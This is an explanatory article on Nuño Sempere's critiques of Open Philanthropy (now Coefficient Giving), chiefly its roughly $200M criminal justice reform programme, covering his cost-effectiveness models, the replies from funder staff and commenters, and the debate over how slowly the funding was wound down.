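# Nuño Sempere's critiques of Open Philanthropy and effective altruism institutions

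## Sempere, Open Philanthropy and the criminal justice programme

Nuño Sempere is a forecaster and researcher who has criticised the main institutions of effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of his criticism concerns Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He argues that its roughly $200M of grants for criminal justice reform in the United States probably did much less good than the same money could have done elsewhere, and that the organisation was slow to act on this. In later essays, he argues that people in the movement defer too readily to the funder, that too much of the money comes from one fortune, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the community, has overbuilt its online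 forum. Staff of these organisations and other members of the movement have replied to him, some in the comments on his posts.

### Sempere and his texts

According to his profile on the EA Forum, CEA's discussion site, Sempere runs Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks and publishes a weekly brief on them. He funded its start with profits from a consultancy, Shapley Maximizers. Earlier, he worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, where he programmed Metaforecast, a search engine for predictions.

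Sempere's reputation rests first on forecasting. He and two colleagues entered CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition later known as INFER, as Samotsvety. Contestants get a Brier score, which measures the squared gap between their probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page gives the team's score relative to other forecasters as −0.912 in 2020, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and −3.259 in 2021, against −0.889. This record is a good reason to take his probabilities seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his estimate of what a prison reform campaign is worth, because he can't check that estimate against a known answer as he can with a tournament question.

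Sempere also estimated the value of grants, and had published a good deal of this work before he turned to Open Philanthropy. His list of his writings includes a follow-up on what the Long Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grantees had achieved, "shallow evaluations" of organisations that work on the long-term future, an external evaluation of the EA Wiki, a comparison of the first ten posts to win the EA Forum's prize, and a piece asking what the community's norms around privacy and evaluation should be. On 17 March 2022, he wrote on his blog, *Measure is unceasing*, that he was drafting a document about things that confused him in Open Philanthropy. His review of the criminal justice programme came out three months later.

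Sempere had a stake in how funders use numbers, though this doesn't determine whether his figures are right. By June 2022, QURI had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Sempere (2023) wrote in *Some melancholy about the value of my work* that the Future Fund had been using some of QURI's tools, and that Open Philanthropy, the other foundation that might have wanted them, showed little interest in his "estimate everything" approach. He also asked the EA Infrastructure Fund to pay for a larger review of EA and Open Philanthropy, without success. However, Open Philanthropy did commission a list of questions about AI progress that he published in December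 2023.

Four texts matter most for what follows:

- *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (June 2022) is the longest and the only one with a cost-effectiveness model at its centre. Open Philanthropy's staff read it before publication. Sempere labelled it as "dwelling on the negatives", and added that he still thought the organisation one of the best in philanthropy.
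- *Brief thoughts on CEA's stewardship of the EA Forum* (15 October 2023) is a blunt post in which Sempere argues that the forum was lean in 2018–2019 and has since become bloated. He doubts that it is worth about $2M a year, and admits that he has not modelled this in depth.
- *Auftragstaktik* (30 November 2023) is a short essay on a Prussian doctrine of command. The commander sets a clear objective and supplies the tools, and subordinates decide how to reach it. Sempere prefers it both for giving orders and for taking them, and contrasts it with micromanagement.
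- *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (5 March 2024) draws on his own experience and disillusionment. He advises ordinary members to notice that taking EA money has costs, to compare the movement with their other options, and "to walk away more often".

A companion piece, *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (25 April 2023), discusses one of Open Philanthropy's methods. Sempere did not return to these themes at length on his blog in the rest of 2024, up to early December, but he made shorter remarks in *NunoSempere's Quick takes*, a thread he opened on the EA Forum in 2020. In June 2024 he wrote that the moderators should be more lenient with valued contributors who have a bad day, and in November he criticised Open Philanthropy's main donor for reportedly backing nothing even slightly right of centre.

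### The funder and its relatives

That donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation, Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy developed as the staff who find and investigate grants for it. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones. Originally called GiveWell Labs, it became independent in June 2017, with its own staff, money and board, but it has remained a major funder of the charities GiveWell recommends. Two of those charities are often mentioned in arguments about Sempere's review: the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bednets, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people and which GiveWell long used as its standard of comparison.

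When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give over $4 billion. The change came with an effort to attract other donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Nearly everything Sempere wrote about happened before the name change.

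CEA is a separate organisation from all of these. It receives money from the movement's donors, and Sempere criticises it mainly as the owner of the EA Forum, where he used to publish most of his work.

### QALYs, the 100x bar and worldview diversification

Comparing a bednet with a prison reform campaign requires a common unit. Sempere uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. A year at 80% of full health counts as 0.8 QALYs. Open Philanthropy mostly uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is roughly a year of healthy life lost. If a charity prevents an illness that would have made ten years of someone's life 20% as bad as death, it averts two DALYs. The two units come from different methods of weighting ill health, but Sempere treats them as similar for comparisons this rough.

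*Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021) describes how Open Philanthropy places income on the same scale. Open Philanthropy assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. A 1% raise is then worth the same to everybody, and an extra dollar is worth 1/c to a person whose income is c. A dollar therefore does 100 times as much good for someone earning $500 a year as for someone earning $50,000. Open Philanthropy defines "1x" as the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so a grant at 100x does 100 times as much good per dollar.

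The number 100 came from GiveDirectly, whose recipients lived on about $0.79 a day, or $290 a year, while average income in the United States was about $34,000. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (Berger, 9 July 2019) calculates that $34,000 would double one average American's income for a year or, after about 10% for overheads, double the incomes of some 106 recipients. The organisation calls its ratio very rough, and using $50,000 instead of $34,000 would raise it to about 155. Since cash transfers could absorb almost any sum, Open Philanthropy reasoned that it should not make grants it expected to do less good per dollar than cash. This minimum, called the funding bar, was initially 100x.

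In the formula that Sempere quotes from Open Philanthropy, averting a year of prison was worth $50,000 and averting a year of jail was worth $100,000. The staff wanted at least a hundredfold return on criminal justice grants, so they could pay at most $500 to avert a year of prison or $1,000 to avert a year of jail, and less after discounting for the chance that the reform would fail or would have happened anyway.

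By 2019 cash no longer looked like the best large-scale alternative. The number of GiveWell-recommended charities that beat cash transfers had grown from three in 2015 to seven by the end of 2018, and GiveWell estimated that these seven did about 5 to 15 times as much good per dollar as cash. That is 500x to 1,500x in Open Philanthropy's units, which Berger rounded to 1,000x and suggested was now the relevant bar. With a DALY valued at $50,000, a charity reached 1,000x if it averted one for $50.

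Figures from different years are not directly comparable because the units changed. In 2021 Open Philanthropy doubled the value it put on a DALY to $100,000, so 1,000x now means averting one for $100. The organisation estimated that the new bar was about 20% lower than the old one after adjusting for the change of units. The bar later rose to about 2,000x. In July 2026, in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the organisation brought it back to roughly 1,000x because it expected much more money in the coming years. GiveWell counts a gift to GiveDirectly as 1x, so its multiples are far smaller for the same charities.

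A single bar works only where people agree on what they are counting. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and its head at the time, estimated that campaigns against battery cages bought a year of improved hen life for about $0.01, while AMF saved a year of human life for about $100. On these figures, the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective if a hen's year counts as much as a human's, but do no good at all if it counts for nothing. How much a hen's year should count is a disagreement about values that more research may never resolve.

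Karnofsky's answer was worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each set of debatable beliefs that the organisation finds highly plausible, without first ranking them all on one scale. One argument for this is diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good to fund as each of the others, and that ten times the money behind any one of them does only twice the good. Backing the best one alone yields 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spreading the same money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky added that this argument fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better than the rest. He also argued that if people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich, they would want the rich one to fund everybody's causes to some extent. A third argument was that staff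 who know several fields can shift money later if the organisation's views change.

Criminal justice reform fits awkwardly into this scheme. Like bednets, it helps living humans, and Open Philanthropy later put both in one portfolio, Global Health and Wellbeing, whose grants are supposed to meet a common bar. Favaloro and Berger reserved worldview diversification for comparisons with farm animals and the far future, though they left open whether the human portfolio should have its own divisions. Berger had also acknowledged in 2019 that some people feel stronger duties to their fellow citizens, and that the organisation should arguably give such views some weight.

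### The programme from 2013 to 2021

The earliest criminal justice grants in Sempere's count date from 2013, during the GiveWell Labs period. Karnofsky (2014) explained the choice in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*. Several people had told the staff that tight government budgets, low crime rates and new interest among conservatives had created an opportunity for reform that might not last. Imprisonment also caused much suffering and expense, and some promising approaches had few other donors. Karnofsky granted that other causes had higher humanitarian stakes or were more neglected, but they generally lacked such an opportunity. He had already identified promising grantees. The team then paused to look at other fields, and he thought it quite likely that criminal justice would become a lasting priority.

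In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn as its programme officer for criminal justice, to find grants in the field and argue for them internally. The organisation described its expansion into the field as substantially a "bet on Chloe". It said at the time that she was probably less quantitatively inclined than most of GiveWell's employees, but called this a minor concern because it wanted different abilities in the role.

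In a July 2019 post, Berger compared the programme with the rising bar for cost-effectiveness. Since 2015 the organisation had given about $100M for policy work in the United States, including criminal justice, another $100M for scientific research, and about $300M on GiveWell's recommendations. Berger looked at the largest policy and science grants and found 33, worth $73M in total, for which staff had roughly estimated cost-effectiveness beforehand. All 33 exceeded 100x, but only eight, worth about $32M, reached 1,000x, and more than half of that $32M went to Target Malaria, which is unrelated to criminal justice. He thought the estimates were probably too generous because programme officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. He nevertheless defended the work as an experiment worth running, and wrote that the organisation was "not planning any rapid changes in direction".

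Open Philanthropy made large grants in the months after the post. Sempere lists $10M for the Alliance for Safety and Justice, $7.8M for The Justice Collaborative, $4.2M for the Texas Organizing Project and $4M for Impact Justice, among others, many of them spread over several years. He and the staff disagree about whether these grants amounted to a surge in spending. Karnofsky still listed criminal justice reform among the major focus areas in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*.

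In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that Cockburn and her colleague Jesse Rothman would continue the programme's work at a new body, Just Impact, with about $50M in seed money over three and a half years. Staff had been discussing a different structure for more than a year. Open Philanthropy repeated its 2019 reasoning that giving large amounts to GiveWell's top charities was more cost-effective than funding programmes for citizens of wealthy countries. It also praised the team, which it believed had influenced the field's priorities, drawn in other major donors and contributed to some notable wins, and it left open further support after the seed grant.

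Sempere puts the total for 2013 to 2021 at $199,574,123. Open Philanthropy's announcement gives a smaller figure, "more than $130 million over six years", which appears to exclude the $50M for Just Impact. Adding that gives more than $180M, and the longer period in Sempere's count may explain the remaining difference.

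## Was criminal justice reform worth the money?

By 2021, Open Philanthropy agreed with Sempere that GiveWell's top charities were more cost-effective than its criminal justice work. The dispute is about how large the gap was, and whether reform was at least more cost-effective than cash transfers, the programme's original standard.

### The model

Sempere multiplied six uncertain quantities to estimate the QALYs that a nationwide reform campaign would bring, then divided the campaign's cost by the result. He used Squiggle, a language that QURI was developing for such estimates. Each input is a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. Squiggle treats these ranges as lognormal, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as it is to be less than half of it. The median of each range is the square root of the product of its two ends.

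| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People in US prisons and jails | 1.5M–2.5M | 1.94M |
| Reduction if the reform succeeds | 25–75% | 43% |
| QALYs lost per year in prison | 0.2–6 | 1.1 |
| Years by which the campaign speeds up the reform | 5–50 | 15.8 |
| Chance of success | 1–10% | 3.2% |
| Share of the impact due to the money | 50–100% | 71% |
| Cost of the campaign | $2B–$20B | $6.3B |

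A 75% reduction would still leave the United States with twice Spain's incarceration rate. A prison harm of 0.2 means a year inside is 80% as good as a normal year, while a harm of 6 means it is bad enough to cancel out five good years. The campaign gets credit only for making the reform happen sooner, because the same change might have come later anyway. The 50–100% share allows for other funders and activists' work.

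Multiplying the first six midpoints gives about 325,000 QALYs. Dividing $6.3B by that gives about $19,000 per QALY, which matches Sempere's reported median. His 90% interval runs from $1,300 to $290,000. The harm of prison contributes more to this spread than any other input, and his range for it favors reform. The range averages about 1.9 QALYs lost per year in prison, which makes a typical year there considerably worse than a year of not being alive.

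### Three averages from one model

The review originally gave an average cost of $76,000 per QALY. Commenters pointed out that this was the wrong average. If you average the cost per QALY across scenarios, the ones where the money achieves almost nothing dominate the result.

The July 2022 EA Forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, which uses Sempere's review as an example, explains the problem with a hypothetical programme that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The cost per life is $10,000, $100 or about $50, and the average of these figures is roughly $3,400. But anyone who funds many such programmes saves, on average, 100 lives per $10,000, or one life per $100.

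Sempere's model gives three different averages depending on the order of the operations:

- The mean of cost divided by QALYs is $76,000.
- The mean cost divided by the mean number of QALYs is $8,160.
- The mean number of QALYs per dollar, turned back into dollars per QALY, is $5,000.

A donor with a fixed budget wants the most expected QALYs per dollar, so the $5,000 figure answers the question best. The July 2022 post at first recommended the second method, but its author switched to the third in late 2023 after readers objected. In his 22 June 2022 correction, Sempere added the $8,160 figure, mentioned the $5,000 one, and advised readers to look at the intervals instead of the means. He said in the comments that he wasn't very certain about his choice.

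There is a better argument for $8,160 than the one he gave. His model treats the cost and the chance of success as independent, so some scenarios pair a $2B campaign with a 10% chance and others pair a $20B campaign with a 1% chance. One commenter objected that spending more should raise the chance of success. If the two rose exactly in step, the third method would also give about $8,160. (This last calculation uses Sempere's inputs but is not his.)

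### Bednets, cash and Rikers

Sempere built similar models for three alternatives. He assumed that AMF, the bednet charity, saves a life for $3,000–$10,000, and that the person then lives another 30–70 years, each worth 0.2–1 QALYs. For GiveDirectly, he used his colleague Sam Nolan's estimate that doubling someone's consumption for a year costs about $120–$960, and valued each doubling at 0.2–1.3 QALYs.

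The third estimate was for a campaign to close Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, which he chose as a standout opportunity within criminal justice. He assumed a jail population of 5,000–10,000 and a campaign that would cost $5M–$15M and have a 7–50% chance of bringing the closure forward by 5–20 years. The other inputs were the same as for national reform.

| Option | 90% interval per QALY | Mean cost ÷ mean QALYs | From mean QALYs per dollar |
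|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | $90–$800 | $245 | $215 |
| GiveDirectly | $160–$2,700 | $690 | $460 |
| Closing Rikers | $200–$19,000 | $837 | $750 |
| Systemic reform | $1,300–$290,000 | $8,160 | $5,000 |

Sempere published only the bottom figure in the last column; the other three are calculations from his inputs. The ranking is the same under both methods. On his corrected figures, systemic reform is about 33 times worse than bednets and 12 times worse than cash. The correction changed the estimate for Rikers much more. Rikers had cost $5,000 per QALY against $900 for GiveDirectly, and after the correction it was only about 20% more expensive than cash.

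At the corrected rates, the programme's $200M would buy about 24,500 QALYs through systemic reform, 290,000 through cash transfers and 816,000 through AMF. Open Philanthropy reported that GiveWell's top charities other than GiveDirectly could use another $290M in the short term at the end of 2018, so they had room for the money. Sempere's numbers may understate the gap, since they imply that AMF is less than three times as cost-effective as cash transfers, while GiveWell put its other top charities at 5 to 15 times.

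Sempere is reassured that the intervals for AMF and systemic reform don't overlap. I don't give this much weight, because the intervals only reflect his own uncertainty about the inputs, and other informed people chose very different ones.

### What a chance of reform costs

The most direct challenge came from a commenter on Sempere's review who disclosed having received significant funding from Open Philanthropy. The commenter guessed that a $500M–$5B campaign would have a 5–50% chance of achieving the same 25–75% reduction. That is a quarter of Sempere's cost and five times his chance of success, which makes reform 20 times cheaper. In his model, these estimates give about $400 per QALY, which is more cost-effective than cash and fairly close to bednets.

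The commenter's main evidence was that the US incarceration rate had fallen by 20% between 2008 and 2019, so large reductions were clearly possible. Sempere replied that a reduction counts only if it would not have happened without the money. The commenter then tried to allow for this:

- Advocacy causes half of all policy change, and Open Philanthropy supplies a quarter of the field's funding.
- A further 20% reduction is 50% likely, so the funder's share of the chance is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 6.25%.
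- A 20% reduction for ten years, among 2 million prisoners who each lose one QALY a year, is worth 4 million QALYs.
- The expected gain is therefore 250,000 QALYs for $250M, or $1,000 per QALY.

This estimate is worse than Sempere's figure for cash, but eight times better than his figure for reform. Its weak point is the assumption that advocacy causes half of all change, for which the commenter gave no evidence. Sempere's assumption of 1–10% has no firmer basis. Another commenter found that range plausible, but added that 1–3% or 10–50% might have seemed just as plausible.

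The political record gives some reason to doubt the optimistic range. One commenter recalled that in 2014 many people expected a bipartisan deal in Congress, and that a small push might have been enough. Congress passed only a limited law, and not until the end of 2018, although states and cities made more progress. The commenter who proposed the higher odds also thought the field had weakened reform politically by neglecting its original aim of reducing both crime and incarceration.

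A different commenter compared Sempere's costs with those of other policy campaigns. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, had studied hundreds of campaigns and estimated that a new charity could attempt a policy change for $1M–$1.5M, with a 10–50% chance of success. Sempere's national campaign was roughly 10,000 times as expensive. The commenter acknowledged that successful campaigns are easier to find and study, which would make the estimates too low.

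Sempere answered that selection explains most of the difference. Charity Entrepreneurship starts with a large pool of ideas and keeps the ones that look important, neglected and easy to achieve, such as tobacco taxes in poor countries. Criminal justice reform is politically contested, helps an unpopular group and takes place in an expensive country. This is a good reply about national reform, since passing one tobacco tax and releasing half a million prisoners are hardly comparable policy changes. It is less convincing against the commenter's other suggestion, that a good team could keep finding targets like Rikers.

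Sempere had looked through the grants and found few with such a clear path to results. Open Philanthropy was hoping for a few big successes that would make up for many failures, but Rikers is too small to play that role. On Sempere's inputs, a successful closure is worth about 49,000 QALYs on average, so the programme would have needed about six of them to match $200M in cash transfers. (Again, this is a calculation from his inputs, not his own result.)

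### Rikers since the review

In the same exchange, Sempere said he would now raise his estimate of the chance of closing Rikers by 2027 from 7–50% to 20–70%. He didn't rerun the model, but the change would raise the average chance from about 22% to 40% and lower the cost from $837 to about $465 per QALY. That is less than his $690 estimate for cash transfers but still nearly twice his estimate for bednets.

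Rikers will not close by the legal deadline of August 2027, which city leaders had already conceded they would miss (Kost, 2026, *Mamdani lays out plan to close Rikers by 2032*). On 20 November 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani released a plan to replace Rikers with four smaller jails and three hospital units. The first jail will open in Brooklyn in 2029 and the last by the end of 2032, according to *Mayor Mamdani Releases City’s First Comprehensive Plan to Close Rikers Island* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The City Council still has to change the legal deadline.

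The effect of the delay on Sempere's estimate depends on when Rikers would have closed without the campaign. If it would have closed in 2037, then closing it in 2032 instead of 2027 cuts the gain from ten years to five. The cost doubles to about $930 per QALY, which is again worse than cash transfers. If the pandemic and construction delays would also have postponed closure without the campaign, the loss is smaller.

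Closing the complex also doesn't mean releasing everyone in it. The plan aims to cut the city's jail population of 6,600 by about a third, which is near the low end of Sempere's 25–75% range. Kost notes that the population fell below 4,000 during the pandemic and then rebounded, so even this reduction may not last. On the other hand, Sempere's model leaves out the benefit of better conditions for people who remain in jail, which is a large part of the case for the new buildings.

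### Crime, prison costs and backlash

Sempere says his main model leaves out the cost of keeping people in prison, what they could earn outside, the crimes they might commit, and the risk that opponents respond by lobbying for harsher laws. He considers the omission of prison costs and crime among the model's weakest points, and adds both in a very rough appendix.

The appendix values the savings at $14,000–$70,000 per prisoner per year and converts them to QALYs at $50,000 each. This adds about 0.7 QALYs to the 1.9 gained from each year of prison averted. New crimes subtract about 0.14. However, Sempere defines a variable for the number of crimes that a person commits before being caught again, 1 to 10, and then never uses it. Including it raises the loss to about 0.55 QALYs. Either way, the net effect is to make reform some 10–30% better, which barely dents a 33-fold gap. (Sempere doesn't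 report these averages; they follow from the ranges in his appendix.)

The best evidence on crime in this debate comes from Open Philanthropy itself. Roodman (2017), in *Reasonable Doubt*, summarised his review of about three dozen studies for the organisation. He got or reconstructed the data and code for eight of them, found significant problems in seven, and ended up reinterpreting four. He concluded that releasing more people at the margin would have about zero net effect on crime outside prison, for three reasons:

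- Longer sentences hardly deter crime. Even before his reanalysis, the studies suggested that a 10% longer sentence reduced crime by only about 1%.
- Prison does stop people from committing crimes outside while they are there. After California's 2011 reform, each person-year of reduced imprisonment led to about 6.7 more property crimes.
- Time in prison tends to make people commit more crime after release, which typically cancels out the earlier reduction.

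Roodman also worked out a pessimistic case, in which prison reduces crime in all three ways. He estimated the benefits of averting a year of imprisonment at $92,000, mostly from taxpayer savings and the value of freedom. He put the cost of the extra crime at $22,000–$92,000, so reform roughly breaks even at worst.

Sempere gives this review almost no weight when considering systemic reform, because the studies measure small changes over a few years and he is modelling a reduction of 25–75%. He is inclined to accept that small changes have little effect on crime within one generation, but he expects crime to rise over a few generations if it becomes more rewarding. He is right that the studies don't cover such large changes or long periods, but he has little evidence for his own view and admits that he doesn't know the literature well. His one example is rising crime in San Francisco after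 a shift to lighter sentences. A commenter showed that the newspaper article behind it had misused the data, and Sempere added a note to his own review.

If Sempere is right about crime, his conclusion gets stronger, since his main model assumes no extra crime. The same goes for backlash. In the comments he gave a toy example where a 25% chance that reform does as much harm as it would otherwise do good halves its expected value.

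### Buying a movement

Some defenders of the programme think that counting QALYs overlooks the programme's purpose. A commenter who had worked with the criminal justice team for about four months argued that the grants built a movement. The commenter said the field barely existed in 2015, but by 2021 it had attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from other major funders and helped sympathetic officials win office across the country. The commenter also thought that it was too early to judge the results and that the team's methods could be useful to other movements.

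A movement can be worth funding, but its value still depends on what it later achieves, so this argument supports a different estimate rather than no estimate. The outside money allows a rough one. Suppose that money does as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy's and would otherwise have done none. On Sempere's figures, each dollar of grants would then have to attract about 11 more for systemic reform to match cash. For a $200M programme, that is over $2B, well above the "hundreds of millions", even if none of the outside money would have gone to the field anyway.

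The political gains are harder to measure. A movement that changed public opinion for decades could be worth far more than the money it raised. However, one commenter who broadly agreed with Sempere thought rising crime had made reform less bipartisan from about 2020.

### Open Philanthropy's own estimate

Sempere quotes a 2020 interview in which Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said that it came out at around 250x after "a lot of hedging and assumptions and guessing", against about 1,000x for GiveWell's charities. She thought the true figure was closer to 1,000x because the opportunity for reform was temporary, the estimate left out many benefits, and an empty jail bed might be worth $250,000 a year instead of the $100,000 Open Philanthropy assumed. Still, she told donors who wanted to be as certain as possible of helping the most to give to deworming.

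At 250x, criminal justice reform was a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities but two and a half times as cost-effective as cash. In Sempere's model, it is one-twelfth as cost-effective as cash. Different estimates of the harm of prison don't explain this gap, because Sempere's estimate is higher. Open Philanthropy valued the harm of a year in prison at $50,000, the same as one DALY at the time, while Sempere's range averages almost twice that.

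The difference comes from how much prison time a dollar averts. A return of 250x on $50,000 means averting a year of prison for $200, while Sempere's inputs imply a cost of about $15,000. For Rikers, assuming his revised odds and an on-time closure, averting a year of jail costs about $870, just under the $1,000 limit implied by Open Philanthropy's original 100x bar.

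## Why the funding continued, and how far to trust the funder

Sempere's second charge is about when the grants were made, so it doesn't depend on his estimate of cost per QALY. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy published its own comparison, in which GiveWell's charities beat most of its American grants. By Sempere's count, it then gave criminal justice reform another $100M, half of the programme's total. He describes this money as two "golden parachutes": about $50M in large grants to organisations in the field in 2019, and $50M in 2021 to launch Just Impact.

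He also worries about what this means for later experiments. A funder that hires someone to try out a new field needs to be able to stop cheaply if the results are disappointing, and Sempere doubts that Open Philanthropy would have agreed beforehand to spend $100M on leaving the field.

### What the staff knew in July 2019

The 2019 comparison was less decisive than the charge suggests. Open Philanthropy thought it more likely than not that better estimates would make its American and scientific grants look even weaker next to GiveWell's charities, but it was far from certain. When Berger weighted the 33 estimates by grant size, their average came out slightly above the new 1,000x bar, because a few grants looked extremely promising. He planned to keep giving at about the same level while the organisation built a team to evaluate its impact. It had "no current plans" to leave any field, and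 if it later decided to, it would give its main grantees ample warning and at least another year of funding.

The evaluation went slowly. In his review of 2019, Karnofsky reported one finished case study, "hints of impact" in criminal justice and farm animal welfare, and no repeatable method yet. A separate team under Berger was looking for causes that could beat GiveWell's charities. Karnofsky hoped that within a year the team would have a rough model of how to split the money between those charities and other work that helps people today. Open Philanthropy announced the spin-off near the end of 2021, so the staff took more than two years to act on the main comparison, which they had in mid-2019.

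### Where the 2019 spike came from

Aaron Gertler, replying for Open Philanthropy in the comments on Sempere's review, explained that the programme had a steady budget of about $25M a year from 2017 through 2021. The public grants database made 2019 look unusual because it lists the full value of a multi-year grant in the first year. Three $3M payments in 2019, 2020 and 2021 appear as one $9M grant in 2019. The team made several grants like this in the second half of 2019, but it spent $24M that year, slightly under budget.

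These figures fit the others. The seven large grants Sempere lists total $33.75M, which is more than one year's budget, so later budgets must have covered part of them. Five years at $25M plus $50M for Just Impact makes $175M, which leaves about $25M of his $200M for the programme's early years.

However, the reply only removes the spike. Two and a half years of spending at the normal rate, from July 2019 to the end of 2021, comes to $62.5M, and adding Just Impact brings the total to about $112M. Open Philanthropy had probably promised some of that before July 2019, which would put the figure closer to Sempere's $100M. He has the amount about right, but it included one exit grant instead of two, and the rest was ordinary spending that continued.

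Ordinary spending can still be expensive. At the 250x that Chloe Cockburn quoted in 2020, each $25M year did about as much good as $6M given to GiveWell's charities would have done at 1,000x. By Open Philanthropy's own rough numbers, then, two and a half more years cost the equivalent of about $47M in donations to those charities. (Neither side made this calculation.)

Sempere accepted the accounting but remained suspicious. Earlier grants in the field had not committed so much future funding, and he wondered why the team had started doing this just after the July post. He wrote out the exchange as a dialogue but left it unresolved because he didn't know what Gertler would say.

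A flat budget shows that the team didn't spend more, but a three-year grant signed in late 2019 still makes it harder to stop funding in 2020 or 2021. One innocent explanation for the longer grants is that grantees had just learned from the July post that their funding was uncertain, and longer grants would have reassured them, though there is no direct evidence for this. Sempere himself noticed that recorded grants also rose in Open Philanthropy's other causes in 2019, which makes special treatment for criminal justice less likely.

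### The case for leaving slowly

Gertler defended the slow exit on two grounds. Some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared that Open Philanthropy would change its priorities and force them to fire people or abandon projects halfway. Good programme officers have other job offers and may not accept a post that could disappear at any moment. He weighed these against the drawback of funding work below the bar for longer, and thought the organisation had struck an appropriate balance, especially since this was one of its first programmes and it had no experience of closing one.

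He also conceded that it might have earned the same trust with less money and more staff time. At that point it had plenty of money but too few staff to manage it all, and other projects needed those staff. Sempere had allowed for something like this in his review, writing that reallocating $100M may not have been the best use of the leadership's attention.

The size of the Just Impact grant is harder to defend than the decision to make it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy promised at least a year of extra funding, but its seed money for Just Impact was meant to last three and a half years, at roughly $14M a year, a little over half the old budget. Part of the reasoning was that Just Impact could raise much more from other donors, which could lift a grant from below the funding bar to above it. One commenter asked whether those donors might otherwise have given to something better.

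Open Philanthropy set clearer expectations for later programmes. When it began work on South Asian air quality and on global aid policy, it said it expected to continue for at least five years. But the donors can still change their minds. In June 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding a handful of smaller causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise".

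### Sincere bets and other pressures

Sempere collected possible explanations for the programme by talking to people while he was drafting. Several of them treat it as a sincere bet:

- **Early estimates.** In 2015 nobody knew how many excellent charities GiveWell would find, and an optimist about reform could have expected it to compete.
- **Learning.** A modest investment could show whether the field deserved ten times as much, and teach the staff how to make grants for policy work.
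- **Leverage.** Early money could support future leaders and influence what other donors did.

The staff told Sempere that these three sounded most true. He was sceptical about learning, because he guessed that the programme officers would keep most of the knowledge. Gertler disagreed. He said that over six years the organisation had learned a lot about funding advocacy from Cockburn, its first programme officer, and that it had changed its process to give more weight to the quality of a grantee's leadership, partly because of her.

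The other explanations involve some distortion. Moskovitz and Tuna may have progressive beliefs that influenced what they funded, or what they thought was effective. The organisation worried about pandemics and AI, and may have wanted a cause that made it look less strange. People who choose to work in a field tend to overrate it, and have little incentive to look for evidence that something better should replace it. Once the programme was running, inertia could have kept it going, as could the awkwardness of ending what the organisation had called a "bet on Chloe".

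A few people outside the organisation, mostly longtermists (who give priority to the far future), thought the donors' politics and the concern for image were more likely explanations than the official reasons. Sempere thinks the leaders were mostly reasoning about estimates, learning and leverage, but within limits that the donors' politics and conventional morality helped to set. He called all of this speculation and was unsure how sincere the decision had been.

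Some public evidence supports a mild version of the image hypothesis. In its 2019 post, Open Philanthropy said that working in many causes gave the public an accurate picture of its values and made the organization a more appealing place to work. It counted both as minor reasons for working that way.

The evidence about politics is mixed. One commenter found on the grantees' websites that Color Of Change, which got $2.5M, listed "dismantling right-wing and white nationalist infrastructure/support" among its aims. Another grantee, Mijente, was mobilising Latino voters against Donald Trump. A member of Open Philanthropy's grants team replied in a personal capacity that a contract can restrict how a grantee spends the money. Color Of Change could use its grant only for work on prosecutors and for advocacy around the film *Just Mercy*.

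Such restrictions do less than they seem to, because if an organisation was going to spend its own money on prosecutors anyway, a restricted grant frees that money for something else. Another commenter thought this happens nearly 100% of the time in organisations with many projects and plenty of unrestricted funds. Sempere added that grantees who don't share the funder's goals may do the work less well, and guessed that this could make it 2 to 100 times less effective. Still, the presence of left-wing grantees doesn't show that the donors' politics drove the choice, because the programme also funded conservative groups, and most organisations that campaign to reduce imprisonment will have political views.

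A simpler explanation for the delay is that failed advocacy is hard to interpret. The commenter who recalled the optimism of 2014 suggested that the staff kept seeing reasons to continue. They had partial successes by 2016 or 2017, Trump signed a limited reform in 2018, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020 brought the subject new attention and money. After each event, someone could reasonably believe the next campaign was more likely to succeed. This can explain two slow years without any hidden motive, though it doesn't excuse ignoring the comparison with GiveWell's charities.

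### The argument over personal criticism

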